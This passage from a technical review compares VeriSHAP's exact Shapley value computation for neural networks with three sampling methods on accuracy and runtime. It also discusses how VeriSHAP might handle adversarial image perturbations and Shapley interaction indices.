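Boetius and colleagues used exact values for neural networks with more than 20 features to measure the errors of three sampling methods, KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP and TreeMSR (the regression adjustment with trees described earlier). LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as in earlier tests on smaller games. TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets. It had the lowest average error in the tests by Witter and colleagues, but the larger games in those tests came from tree-based models.

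They also gave each method as many samples as the graphics processor's memory allowed and repeated each estimate 100 times to see how much it varied. None of the sampling methods became as accurate as VeriSHAP. A single estimate was much faster, but the 100 repetitions often took longer than computing the exact values (times in seconds):

| Method | Mushroom | Default | Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSHAP, exact values | 25 | 133 | 316 |
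| KernelSHAP, 100 estimates | 346 | 123 | 351 |
| LeverageSHAP, 100 estimates | 291 | 324 | 314 |
| TreeMSR, 100 estimates | 895 | 132 | 341 |

The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to sampling. It measures the error of single estimates, but averaging 100 of them would reduce the random error by a factor of 10. The memory limit also depends on the implementation, because a program can run coalitions through the network in batches. Sampling would still provide only probable error margins, whereas VeriSHAP's bounds are guaranteed, apart from rounding.

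### Applying VeriSHAP to perturbations

VeriSHAP could analyse the score game without modification, with x + d as the input to explain, x as the reference, and the difference between the two scores as the output. The score game needs only one reference input, whereas each coalition's worth for the tabular datasets in the table was an average over 100.

Small perturbations might make the bounds tighter. Every image in a branch lies between x and x + d, so the inputs to each unit vary less than when whole blocks turn black. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 0.5 on the original image, and the perturbation pixels can raise this by at most 0.3 or lower it by at most 0.4. Its input then stays between 0.1 and 0.8, so the unit is linear for every coalition. If every unit were linear in this way, VeriSHAP would find the exact values in its first step.

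However, an attacker chooses the perturbation to have a large effect. Many small changes can add up within a unit, and the uncertainty grows from layer to layer. The bounds also have to be narrow compared with the change in z, which might be 10 points even for a small perturbation. L-infinity perturbations often cover the whole image, which would leave few blocks without any effect and make the shortcut that helped on MNIST less useful. Networks such as ResNet-18 are also much deeper than those tested.

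VeriSHAP computes Shapley values, and Boetius and colleagues leave interactions to future work. A natural extension to the Shapley interaction index would divide the contexts of a pair into branches, bound the joint effect in each and use the same weights. The merging interaction would need more care, because it gives joint effects positive weights in small contexts and negative weights in large ones. A branch can contain both kinds of context, so one would have to sum the positive and negative weights separately.

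Boetius and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. Across their tabular datasets, the width of the initial bounds, before any splitting, predicted how many branches the method would need, with a correlation of 0.96 on logarithmic scales. Calculating these initial bounds for an attacked image divided into 64 blocks would take little compute and give an early indication of whether the full calculation is feasible.
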